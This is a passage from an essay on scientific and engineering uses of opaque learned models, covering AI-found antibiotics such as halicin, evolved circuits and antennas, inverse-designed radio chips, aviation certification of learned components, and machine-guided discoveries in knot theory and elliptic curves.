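The large number of candidates is another reason for caution, because even if none of the 2,478 statistics were related to Alzheimer's, about 120 would pass a conventional 5% significance test by chance. To guard against this, Goodfire repeated the selection on 100 random resamplings and kept only the statistics chosen at least 90 times. But all the resamplings came from the same 81 people, so a coincidence in that group could survive, which makes the test on the other 25 people the more important evidence.

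Goodfire also acknowledges that its methods show what drives the model's predictions, but not whether those factors reflect the disease. Fragment length can depend on how a laboratory handles blood. If a tube stands too long, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. If a clinic processed its patients' samples later than those of healthy volunteers, fragment length would differ between the two groups for a reason unrelated to Alzheimer's. Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way. Establishing a biological mechanism would also require laboratory experiments.

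Whatever those tests show, other scientists can check the project's claim without Pleiades, because any laboratory that sequences DNA from blood can measure fragment lengths. Goodfire says Prima Mente needed a shorter list of possible signals before it could confirm any in the laboratory and seek approval from the US drug regulator.

### Halicin, a drug that came before its mechanism

Researchers can check a predicted antibiotic faster than a diagnosis, because a laboratory can test overnight whether the compound stops bacteria from growing. Antibiotics also raise three separate questions: why the model scored the molecule highly, how the molecule kills bacteria, and which part of it chemists can reuse in other drugs.

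Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, tested which of 2,335 compounds inhibited the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*, then trained a network on the results. Like the model that recovered Newton's law, the network treats its input as points joined by lines, in this case atoms joined by bonds. Each bond starts with a list of numbers describing it and the atoms it joins. The network repeatedly updates each list using those of neighbouring bonds, so after a few rounds a list describes a larger piece of the molecule. It then combines the lists, adds some standard chemical properties and calculates the probability that the compound inhibits the growth of *E. coli*.

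The team used the network to rank 6,111 compounds that other researchers had developed or studied for human diseases. Of the 99 highest-scoring compounds that were not in the training data, 51 inhibited *E. coli*, compared with 2 of the 63 lowest-scoring. Halicin, which researchers had studied as a treatment for diabetes, ranked only 89th. The team chose it because it was at an early stage of development, had low predicted toxicity and didn't look like a known antibiotic.

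Chemists often measure likeness by listing the small substructures in two molecules and calculating

similarity = shared substructures / all the different substructures in either molecule

If one molecule has 20 substructures, another has 22 and they share 7, their similarity is 7/35, or 0.2. Halicin's similarity to the nearest antibiotic, metronidazole, was about 0.21.

Halicin killed many kinds of dangerous bacteria, including the one that causes tuberculosis and strains that resist standard drugs. Stokes and colleagues infected wounds on mice with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists the usual treatments. In five of the six mice treated with halicin, the bacteria fell below detectable levels.

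As with aspirin, researchers had to work out how halicin works after discovering that it does. The network could not provide an explanation because its training data recorded only whether each compound stopped growth. Microbiologists usually start by exposing bacteria to a drug until resistant mutants appear, since the mutated gene often reveals the drug's target. After 30 days of exposure to halicin, no resistant mutants had appeared. The team then measured how the drug changed gene activity in *E. coli* and found that the bacteria quickly turned down the genes they need for swimming. Earlier research had linked this reaction to a loss of electrical charge across the cell's membrane.

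Bacteria store energy by pumping protons out through the membrane, which leaves the inside less acidic than the outside and negatively charged. A drug could destroy either the difference in acidity or the voltage, and a fluorescent dye can show which. The dye collects in the membrane when the voltage is high, and glows less there. A drug that destroys the voltage releases the dye, and the glow increases. If a drug destroys the difference in acidity instead, the cell compensates by raising its voltage, the membrane takes up more dye, and the glow fades.

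Halicin made the glow fade immediately, and higher doses had a larger effect. Results from combining it with other drugs were consistent with this. Tetracycline, which needs the difference in acidity to enter the cell, worked less well with halicin, while kanamycin, which needs the voltage, worked better. Halicin was also more potent when more iron was present, so it may bind to iron before it reaches the membrane.

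These experiments give a good answer to the world question, but they don't explain why the network ranked halicin highly. The network may have learned that compounds with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) often stop *E. coli*. Halicin has this group, as do several drugs against bacteria and parasites. Yet halicin worked just as well on *E. coli* that had become resistant to nitrofurantoin, a nitro antibiotic, which suggests that the two drugs kill in different ways. If both guesses are right, the network picked a good drug because of a feature that has little to do with how it works. Nobody has tested this, and chemists who want to design a relative of halicin can't tell from its score which atoms to keep.

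### A substructure behind each prediction

Felix Wong and colleagues, from the same group of laboratories, addressed that problem in 2023. They trained networks to predict whether a compound would stop *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of hospital infections, and whether it would harm human cells. For each promising molecule they then searched for a rationale, meaning a small part of the molecule that gets a high score by itself:

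1. Remove a ring or a few atoms from the edge of the molecule and score what remains.
2. Remove another piece, and try many different orders of removal, spending most of the effort on those that keep the score high.
3. Keep a small piece whose score is still high.

In an invented example, a model gives a molecule with three rings a score of 0.8. Removing the first ring lowers the score to 0.78, so that ring hardly matters. Removing the second as well lowers it only to 0.75, but removing the third lowers it to 0.1, so the third ring is the rationale.

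Like a heat map, a rationale picks out part of the input, but it is much more useful. A heat map that highlights the optic disc doesn't show whether its shape, colour or vessels matter. A rationale is a specific arrangement of atoms, so chemists can look for other compounds that contain it, then buy and test them. They can also check whether the network has merely rediscovered a known type of antibiotic, such as penicillin and its relatives.

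The table compares the searches. Stokes and colleagues ran a second search with a network they had retrained on the results of their earlier tests.

| | Stokes and colleagues, drug library | Stokes and colleagues, larger search | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds in the first training set | 2,335 | 2,335 | 39,312 |
| Compounds scored by computer | 6,111 | 107,349,233 | 12,076,365 |
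| Compounds chosen and tested | 99 | 23 | 283 |
| Result | 51 active, including halicin | 8 active | Two strong candidates from one new class |

The success rates are not directly comparable. For their larger search, Stokes and colleagues picked molecules unlike any known antibiotic, which made success less likely, and counted a molecule as active if it affected at least one of five species. They had also tried a library of 9,997 compounds for tuberculosis, where no compound scored above 0.37. They tested the top 200 anyway, and none worked, so the network's low scores were informative too.

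Wong and colleagues found that the compounds that stopped *S. aureus* were concentrated in groups that shared a rationale. This is reasonable evidence that the rationales captured something about chemistry and not just about the networks. The check was necessary because a fragment left by this pruning can look quite unlike the complete molecules in the training data, so a network's score for it may be unreliable. One group was a new structural class that works against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists many antibiotics. One member of this class reduced MRSA infections in mice in two kinds of test.

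The rationale explains, at least approximately, why the networks scored these compounds highly, and it gives chemists a structure to build on, but it does not explain how the drugs kill bacteria. Researchers again needed laboratory work to investigate that, and it indicated that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, as halicin does. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong calls the evidence "pretty strong" and says that the compounds attack bacterial membranes without doing substantial damage to human ones. No one could have inferred this mechanism from the shared atoms, because the networks had linked them only to whether bacteria grew.

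### Programs that suggest a drug's target

More recently, researchers have used learned models to help find the mechanism itself. Stokes's laboratory has discovered two drugs that interfere with a transport system called Lol. Many bacteria have two membranes, and Lol carries certain proteins from the inner one to the outer one. Without Lol, these bacteria can't maintain their outer membrane, so they die.

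A learned model picked out abaucin, which the laboratory reported in 2023, and the laboratory then found the drug's target. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model scored more than 6,500 compounds for activity against *A. baumannii*. The team then examined nine of them closely, including abaucin. This time resistant mutants did appear, with changes next to a gene for part of the Lol system, and measurements of gene activity confirmed that the drug disrupts protein transport.

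In 2025, a team used a learned model to study how the antibiotic enterololin works, rather than to find it. They found the molecule by testing 10,747 compounds in the laboratory, according to *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*. Enterololin acts on *E. coli* strains associated with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, and has little effect on most of the harmless bacteria there.

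DiffDock, an MIT program that predicts how a small molecule fits onto a protein, supported an existing hypothesis about how the antibiotic enterololin works and made it more specific. According to ContagionLive's *AI Predicts Mechanism of Investigational Antibiotic for Crohn's Disease* (2025), the researchers first read about other antibacterial molecules with similar substructures, and guessed from this that enterololin blocks the Lol system. They then ran DiffDock, which placed enterololin in LolE, the part of the system that picks up the proteins to be transported. *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* (Dillon, 2025), a news item from Stokes's university, overstates the model's part by reporting that AI predicted exactly how the drug works, which it calls a global first.

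DiffDock is an opaque model, and related programs have still placed ATP in a binding site that should no longer hold it. But its prediction was about a particular protein, so the laboratory could test it without knowing how the program had arrived at it. The team grew resistant *E. coli* and found mutations in the genes for LolC or LolE. They also recorded the bacteria's gene activity and used CRISPR to reduce the amount of the suspected target. MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* reports that all these experiments pointed to the same transport system.

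The program mainly saved money. ContagionLive contrasts the 100 seconds it took to make its prediction with an estimated six months and $2 million to explore the idea in the laboratory. But confirming the prediction in the laboratory still took six months and cost about $60,000. Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist whose group developed DiffDock, says in MIT Jameel Clinic's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* that using AI to find out how an antibiotic works is still uncommon.

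Researchers know enterololin's target but not exactly which bacteria it will kill. It is moderately active against *Serratia marcescens*, which belongs to a different family from *E. coli*, but barely affects *A. baumannii*. Gartrell and colleagues suggest that the drug's activity depends on how similar a species' Lol proteins are to those of *E. coli*, not on how closely the two species are related. They can't yet explain the differences in its strength, partly because nobody has determined the structure of the Lol system in *A. baumannii*.

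## Engineering: machine-made circuits and antennas

Researchers did not need to understand the model's score for halicin to show that it cleared infections in mice. Engineers are even freer to work without an explanation, because they can build a device, measure it and scrap it if it fails. Since the 1990s, some have used computers to design circuits and antennas by trial and error. Some of these devices work very well, although nobody can say what each part is for. Here the device itself is unexplained, whether or not a learned model helped to design it.

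### A chip that told two tones apart

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections can be set by software. He wanted the chip to distinguish two tones, of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). He gave the chip no clock. Each cell reacts in less than 5 billionths of a second, and one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long.

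A block of 100 cells had 1,800 settings, each 0 or 1. Thompson chose them with a genetic algorithm, which selects, alters and combines strings of settings much as PySR does with formulas. It started from 50 random strings and ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. To score a string, the program loaded it onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and measured the average output voltage. Strings scored higher the more the averages for the two tones differed.

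The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input, and after about 4,100 its output looked perfect.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant, much as researchers intervene on a neural network's activations. Only 32 cells mattered, and a few of those had no connection through which they could affect the result. Holding one of these constant badly disrupted the circuit, even though its output was not connected to anything. Human designers avoid such effects by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts interact, but nothing in the genetic algorithm favored such designs.

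The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the search. It faltered when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the best string into a different block of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it also did worse on another chip of the same type. But he could fix the circuit without knowing what had gone wrong. A different string from the final generation worked almost perfectly in the new block, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

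Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to explain it. They found that the circuit responds to how long each high pulse of the input lasts, which is 50 microseconds for the fast tone and 500 for the slow one. All the activity they could detect stopped within about 0.02 microseconds of the start of a pulse. Yet the circuit produced the right output within 0.2 microseconds of the pulse's end, so something had measured the pulse's length while they could detect no activity.

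They ruled out hidden signals and heat from the chip itself. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. Their best guess was that a small electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the silicon. They worked out how the rest of the circuit turns this faint effect into a steady output. They also explained why the unconnected cells matter. These cells lie on or next to the path of timing-critical signals, so freezing them changes the delays.

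Even this partial explanation was useful. The search tested each circuit for only five seconds, so it could have produced one that failed after months of normal operation. Thompson and Layzell showed that every high pulse resets the logic to the same state, which makes such a failure very unlikely. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), however, Layzell and Jon Bird found it hard to work out how some evolved oscillators functioned. Other evolved designs are more familiar, and some match designs that people had already patented.

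### An antenna in orbit

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for three satellites that were each about half a metre across. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved one. Each candidate was a list of instructions for bending wire, such as "go forward 1 cm" or "turn". A simulator calculated how the wire would radiate, so they did not need to build each antenna.

Their first design had four identical arms. It was already being tested when NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, so the antenna also had to send some signal straight up. Four identical arms arranged symmetrically cancel each other's signals in that direction, so no design of that kind would have worked. The engineers switched to a single arm and changed the score, which now multiplied penalties for signal reflected back into the transmitter, weak signal in important directions, and unevenness around the spinning satellite.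 They had a new prototype in less than a month.

The winning design was a crooked piece of wire. Its designers knew why four symmetrical arms would fail and used that knowledge to decide where to search, but they had no account of what each bend contributes.

Tests in a radio-quiet chamber confirmed that the new antenna met the requirements, and it went into space on 22 March 2006. On a mock-up of the satellite, two evolved antennas achieved 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a contractor's two conventionally designed antennas. The comparison includes only one contractor's design, so another engineer might have matched the evolved one.

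### Radio circuits designed backwards

Radio chips contain metal patterns that filter, combine and redirect signals. Engineers usually start from a known type of pattern and adjust its dimensions, as *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains. Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton instead start from the behaviour they want and have a computer find the pattern, which is called inverse design. They published a general version for radio chips in 2024 and have also applied inverse design to antennas.

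*AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) quotes Sengupta as writing that one amplifier's layout looked like "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". In Princeton's announcement, which Wireless Design Online (2025) carried, he said, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

*Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner* (Zhou, Chang and Widén, 2026) describes a similar method in full. A Doherty amplifier has two transistors, one of which helps only when the signal is strong. This saves energy because phone signals are usually far below their peak. A metal pattern called the combiner joins the two outputs. Zhou and colleagues divided it into a 15-by-15 grid of squares, each either metal or bare, which allows 2²²⁵ patterns, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷.

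1. They used circuit theory and data on the transistors to calculate what the combiner had to do to a signal.
2. They generated 77,000 random patterns. A solver, which is a program that applies the known equations of electromagnetism, calculated how each one behaves. This took 129 hours.
3. They trained a neural network to predict the solver's results from the pattern.
4. A genetic algorithm started with 4,000 patterns and ran for up to 240 rounds. The network predicted each pattern's behaviour, and patterns closer to the target scored higher.
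5. They checked the winners with the solver, then built and measured them.

The network makes step 4 practical. The search can cover 960,000 candidates, which would take the solver more than two months at the speed of step 2. The network predicts the results for thousands of candidates per second.

The predictions are approximate, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they are less accurate for weak signals. A search through so many candidates also tends to favour patterns that the network overrates, so checking them with the solver is essential. According to Electronics For You, Sengupta likewise says that people must check the Princeton system's results because it sometimes produces faulty layouts.

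Zhou and colleagues built two amplifiers, each using a different pattern that the search had found for the same target. The table shows how much of the supplied power each amplifier converted into radio signal.

| | Solver and circuit simulation | First amplifier, measured | Second amplifier, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| At full power | over 78% | 74% | 76% |
| At one-eighth of full power | over 60% | 55% | about 52% |

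These results are among the best for amplifiers of this type, but they do not clearly beat human designs. In the team's own comparison, a conventionally designed amplifier from 2022 reached about 64% at one-eighth power, although it used a more elaborate design and a lower frequency. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* similarly reports that the Princeton layouts equalled those of experienced engineers and in some cases beat them. The method seems repeatable, as *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) describes a working amplifier of a related type that delivers about 25 watts.

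### Strange shapes without a neural network

Zhou's neural network only speeds up the search. Searches without a neural network produced Thompson's circuit and NASA's antenna, and USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes new chip layouts that also come from search and physics alone. Explaining Zhou's network would therefore not necessarily explain the strange patterns in its designs.

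USC Viterbi argues that no dataset could be large enough to train a network, because a single component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts. The number of layouts alone doesn't prove this. Zhou's 77,000 examples were also a tiny share of the possibilities, and they were enough because similar arrangements of metal have similar effects. Layouts with several layers of metal may still be much harder to learn.

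Searching with the solver alone can even take less time. *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* (2026) describes a method that flips squares individually and found competitive designs in 250–500 simulations, or 6 to 10 hours per design. At 8 hours per design, Zhou's 129 hours of preparation would save time only after about 16 designs. This estimate is rough because the structures and computers differed.

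### Known laws, but no principle to reuse

Physicists have known the laws behind these patterns since the 19th century, and the solver can deduce any pattern's behaviour from them. By Hempel and Oppenheim's standard, that deduction is an explanation. But it doesn't give an engineer the understanding to foresee the effect of a change.

A conventional design shows what is missing. Engineers often need to connect two parts of a circuit that have different resistances, R₁ and R₂, without reflecting the signal. They can use a metal strip a quarter of a wavelength long, with a characteristic resistance (which depends mainly on its width) of

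Z = √(R₁ × R₂)

A strip that connects 12.5 ohms to 50 ohms must have an impedance of 25 ohms. If the 50 becomes 100, the impedance must be about 35 ohms, so the engineer makes the strip narrower. The rule works because the reflections from the two ends of the strip cancel, and it fails at frequencies where the strip is the wrong length for them to cancel.

A pattern of squares offers no such rule, so if the requirements change, the engineer has to search again. The engineer can reuse the procedure, including the trained network, but only for similar problems. A different circuit board or size of square would probably need new simulations. Zhou and colleagues accept that the older methods give insight into how a circuit behaves, but object that these methods restrict designers to a few familiar shapes.

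A principle might still be hidden in the patterns. Different patterns can meet the same target, so researchers could collect thousands of successful ones and look for what they share, as biologists did when they extracted motifs from BPNet. If they found a common arrangement, they could change it in the solver to test whether it matters.

### When a test can replace an explanation

For a combiner, a test can replace an explanation almost completely. Doubling the signal that enters a metal pattern doubles the signal that comes out, and signals at different frequencies don't affect one another. If the pattern has three connections, six measurements of strength and six of timing at each frequency are enough to predict what it will do to any signal at that frequency. An engineer who has made these measurements doesn't need to know what each square is for, just as a mathematician can be sure of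 a computer-checked proof without seeing why the theorem is true.

The output of Thompson's circuit depends on what happened a moment earlier, on its temperature and on the particular piece of silicon, so nobody can measure every combination. He proposed running the search on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only robust circuits would score well. This would test more conditions, but Thompson acknowledged that it couldn't cover them all. Forecasters who trust a weather model because of its record face the same limit when the climate or the input data change.

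Even a solver accounts only for what its equations and data include. In Zhou's table, both amplifiers measured 2 to 4 percentage points below the simulation at full power, and further below it at low power. The measurements show how those two amplifiers perform but don't explain the shortfall.

Unexplained circuits are also harder to repair. In a conventional combiner, each section does a different job, so an engineer who finds a timing error knows which section to examine, but a pattern of squares has no such sections. According to Electronics For You, the Princeton group has developed a setting that produces more conventional layouts, which are easier to analyse and debug. Engineers can then decide whether such a layout is worth some loss of performance.

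### Learned components in aircraft

A learned model that helps design an antenna stays on the ground, so a regulator can assess the antenna like any other. A learned model that runs on an aircraft, such as one that finds the runway in a camera image, is much harder to approve because nobody can test every image it might receive.

Testing alone can't make up for that. Aviation rules generally require catastrophic failures to occur less often than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from flights alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log those hours.

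The European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore also asks for other evidence. Its 2024 guidance covers learned components that assist people or work alongside them and whose parameters stay fixed after approval. Under the guidance, developers should define the conditions in which the component will operate and show that the training and test data represent them. They should also provide evidence that the component will work on new inputs and that small disturbances won't change its output too much. In November 2025 the agency proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

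In its guidance, the agency also asks for explanations suited to the people who need them. A pilot needs to know, in time to act, why the system is recommending something. Engineers and accident investigators need enough recorded data to work out afterwards what the system did. But the agency expects that developers won't always be able to explain a model fully. In those cases, they can reduce the remaining risk in other ways, for example by monitoring the model's output and switching to a conventional system if the output looks wrong.

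## Mathematics: from a trained network to a theorem

A mathematical proof covers every case, even when there are infinitely many, whereas aviation engineers can't test a learned component on every image a camera might take. A proof often also shows why a result holds. Mathematicians have therefore been able to start from a network's unexplained accuracy and end with a full explanation.

### A network trained on knots

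A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string. Two knots count as the same if someone could bend one into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, which are quantities that don't change when the knot bends. Some are geometric, such as the volume of the curved space that surrounds most knots. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, σ, a whole number calculated from any surface that has the knot as its edge.

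Nobody knew of a connection between a knot's signature and its geometry. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) looked for one in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* by training a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. The network was right for 78% of knots it had not seen, compared with a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2. There was clearly some relationship, but the accuracy alone didn't show what it was.

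The team then used attribution, measuring how much the network's error changed when they slightly changed each input. Three inputs stood out. Attribution scores can mislead, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, so it helps that a new network the team trained on those three inputs alone did as well as the original.

All three inputs describe the cusp, a region around the knot whose boundary is shaped like the surface of a doughnut. If one cuts this surface along two curves, it opens out into a flat parallelogram. One curve, the longitude, runs along the knot and becomes a side of length λ. The other, the meridian, circles the string once and becomes the slanted side, which goes *a* units across and *b* units up. The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new invariant, the natural slope:

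slope = λa / (a² + b²)

For a rectangle, *a* is 0 and so is the slope. The more the parallelogram leans, the further the slope tends to be from 0. A simple linear formula that used only the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, the same as the network. The slope turned out to be roughly twice the signature, as in these two examples from Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*:

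| Knot | λ | a | b | Natural slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ | 3.93 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 | 0.51 | −18.61 | −16 |

### A false conjecture and a true theorem

The team first conjectured that the gap between the two numbers is never much larger than the volume of the space around the knot:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the same for all knots. Several large datasets agreed with this. The mathematicians then generated almost 36,000 knots of a special kind, chosen to break the conjecture, and some of them did.

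Each full twist of three neighbouring strands that run in the same direction changes a knot's slope by about 9 and twice its signature by about 8. After 100 twists, these two values have moved about 100 apart, but the volume stays below a fixed limit, so no choice of c₁ and c₂ can work for every knot.

Repeated twisting also creates a very short loop in the space around the knot. The injectivity radius, inj, measures how narrow that space gets outside the cusp, and a short loop makes it small. The corrected statement, which the team proved, is

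|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / inj³

for some constant c. The knots the team examined show that c must be at least 0.234, and they suspect that 0.3 is enough. In a refined version of the theorem, the volume alone limits the gap once one corrects the slope for short loops that link with the knot an odd number of times.

The proof also explains the connection. Davies and colleagues show that every knot with this kind of geometry is the edge of a surface that lies along the cusp at nearly the natural slope. They also limit how complicated the surface can be. Gordon and Litherland had already proved that the signature is half the surface's slope plus a correction no larger than the surface's complexity. The signature must therefore be close to half the natural slope, unless the surface is very complicated.

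That answers the world question, if knots count as part of the world. The model question is less settled. The formula and the network are equally accurate, but they could be right about different knots, and the team didn't show that the network calculates the slope internally. They didn't need to, since the theorem would be true however the network worked.

### How much the network contributed

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) divides the knot project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two. People chose the invariants, defined the slope, looked for counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough to pick three relevant inputs out of twelve. That is plausible, but he didn't try it, and the simplest linear methods could have missed how the slope depends on *a*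 and *b*.

Davis accepts that the network did much more in the team's other project. There it took a graph with up to 362,880 points and output a short polynomial that mathematicians associate with a pair of rearrangements of a list. According to a 40-year-old conjecture, the graph alone determines the polynomial. Attribution picked out one type of line in the graph unusually often, which the mathematicians had not expected. While working out why, they found a way to split the graph into two parts, and proved that every graph has at least one such split from which a formula gives the polynomial. They conjectured that every such split works, and checked this on more than three million graphs. A proof would settle the old conjecture.

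### Waves in the averages of elliptic curves

Murmurations, a pattern in number theory, also came out of work with learned models, but mathematicians have explained only part of it. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² + y = x³ − x. Its rank is 0 if it has finitely many solutions in whole numbers and fractions. Otherwise, the rank is a positive whole number that reflects how large the set of solutions is. According to He, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Murmurations*, no known method provably finds the rank of every curve.

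It is much easier to count solutions "modulo" a prime number p, which means comparing only the remainders after dividing by p. For p = 11, x = 7 and y = 2 is a solution of the equation above, because the left side is 6 and the right side is 336, which also leaves a remainder of 6. This curve has 16 solutions modulo 11. Number theorists record the difference

aₚ = p − number of solutions modulo p

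so here a₁₁ = 11 − 16 = −5.

He and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a curve's rank from a weighted sum of its aₚ values, using 20,000 curves of each rank. It distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with 96% precision, and rank 1 from rank 2 with 99.9% precision. Some success was to be expected, because number theorists have believed since the work of Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer in the 1960s that curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions modulo primes, and so lower values of aₚ. But the classifier's weights spanned hundreds of primes, too many for anyone to take in at once.

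To see how the groups differed, the team calculated averages. They took all the curves whose conductor, a measure of complexity, lay in a certain range, and separated those of even rank from those of odd rank. Then they averaged aₚ over each group for one prime at a time. These are some of the results for conductors from 200 to 400, with 256 cases of even rank and 190 of odd rank (curves with identical aₚ values count as one case):

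| Prime p | Average aₚ, even rank | Average aₚ, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 29 | 0.04 | −0.97 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 73 | −1.04 | −0.34 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

For small primes, the curves of odd rank have more solutions, as expected. Around p = 53 they have fewer, and by p = 97 they have more again. On a graph with many more curves and primes, the averages form two waves that resemble flocks of starlings, or murmurations. When the team compared curves with conductors of 5,000–10,000, 10,000–20,000 and 20,000–40,000, the waves kept their shape, with peaks at the same places relative to the size of the conductors, although the three groups shared no curves.

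Computing the averages requires no machine learning. Experts told the team that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have spotted the pattern in their own data. More elaborate tools, including attribution, also detect it, but they mostly highlight sums that number theorists already used to estimate rank. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a later study in which neural networks learned both the murmurations and the known sums, in proportions that shifted during training. Researchers therefore know two things these networks use, but the murmurations still needed an explanation.

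### What Zubrilina proved

Zubrilina (2023) proved in *Murmurations* that the waves occur in a larger family. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, a very symmetrical function with its own list of aₚ values, but most modular forms don't correspond to any elliptic curve. Zubrilina averaged over all forms of a given type, using the level, their counterpart of the conductor. Instead of separating even rank from odd, she multiplied each aₚ by the form's root number, which is 1 or −1. For elliptic curves, it should be 1 when the rank is even and −1 when the rank is odd.

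For levels between X and 2X, the average for the simplest type of form depends only on y = p/X when X is very large. For y up to 1/4 it is

6.39√y − 11.35y

which rises to about 0.90 at y = 0.08 and falls to 0.36 at y = 0.25. Longer formulas cover larger values of y. The proof uses a trace formula, an identity that turns the average into a sum of quantities called class numbers, whose typical size number theorists can work out. It applies only to levels that no square number greater than 1 divides. *On murmurations* (2026) clarifies several technical points in the proof and replaces some of the arguments.

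Zubrilina says that her theorem doesn't explain the waves in elliptic curves. Elliptic curves are such a tiny part of the family her theorem covers that they could behave differently from the average, and the curve from her theorem doesn't fit their data. Cowan's *Murmurations and explicit formulas* (2023) gives a rough argument for why waves appear, but it ignores an error term that nobody understands. Cowan's later paper, *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024), calls the elliptic curve case "mysterious".

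Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, get closer by ordering the curves by the size of the numbers in their equations instead of by conductor. They conjecture an exact formula for this ordering that agrees well with the data. They can prove a similar formula if they average over all numbers without small prime factors, but not over primes alone. For curves ordered by conductor, as in the original discovery, they call the prospects of even a partial proof "grim". Murmurations in that ordering still lack a formula like the one Balmer had for the hydrogen lines in 1885.

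### Why the method suits mathematics

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) describes the general procedure. Researchers train a model to predict one quantity from others, find out what it relies on, turn that into a precise conjecture and try to prove it. If the conjecture fails, they adjust it, as the knot theorists did. Halverson recommends trying simple models first because people can read their weights directly. In one of his own projects, such a model suggested a new rule about when a certain symmetry appears in string theory, which his team then proved.

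Mathematical data have no measurement errors, so a single knot that doesn't fit a conjecture proves the conjecture false. When one patient in a trial of Alzheimer's tests doesn't fit the pattern, the laboratory may have mishandled the blood. Mathematicians can also produce as many difficult test cases as they like, whereas McAnany and colleagues could report only three designs for moving a nucleosome in yeast.

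A large amount of exact data can still mislead. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. In a running count, the primes with remainder 1 first take the lead at 26,861, after almost 3,000 odd primes. A model trained only on smaller primes would have no example of such a lead. Scientists in other fields have to accept some risk of being misled this way, but mathematicians can remove it with a proof.

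Some results are also much easier to check than to find. Halverson and colleagues trained a program to untangle complicated loops that are not really knotted. It outputs a list of allowed moves, which anyone can follow to check that the loop untangles, without knowing how the program chose them.

Only a few trained networks have led to theorems. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, recalls training a network in 2017 to predict numbers that describe Calabi-Yau manifolds, spaces used in string theory. The network soon passed 90% accuracy but suggested no new theorem. "Accuracy without interpretation is an oracle, and an oracle is not mathematics," he writes. He has since worked on about 100 papers that use AI to guide mathematics or physics.

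Yang-Hui He and colleagues proposed the Birch Test for discoveries by AI. The AI must make the discovery without human steering, people must be able to state it as a precise conjecture, and it must be hard enough to occupy other mathematicians. In his view, no major conjecture has passed yet. The knot result fails because its discoverers could prove it themselves, and murmurations fail because people guided the search. The knot result's failure is good news for anyone who wants explanations, because the explanation came quickly.

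### Proofs that people have yet to understand

In the knot project, people proved a pattern that a machine had found. In 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs of major open problems, and people had to work out what the proofs meant.

Mathematicians can quickly understand and build on a model's proof. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics and that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Halverson reports that nine mathematicians checked and digested the argument in a short companion paper.

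A counterexample can be harder to learn from. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found one to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is that if a polynomial map changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Anyone can check a counterexample by calculation, but the calculation may not show why the conjecture fails. The two-dimensional case is still open, and Yang-Hui He says every mathematician he knows is now fixated on it.

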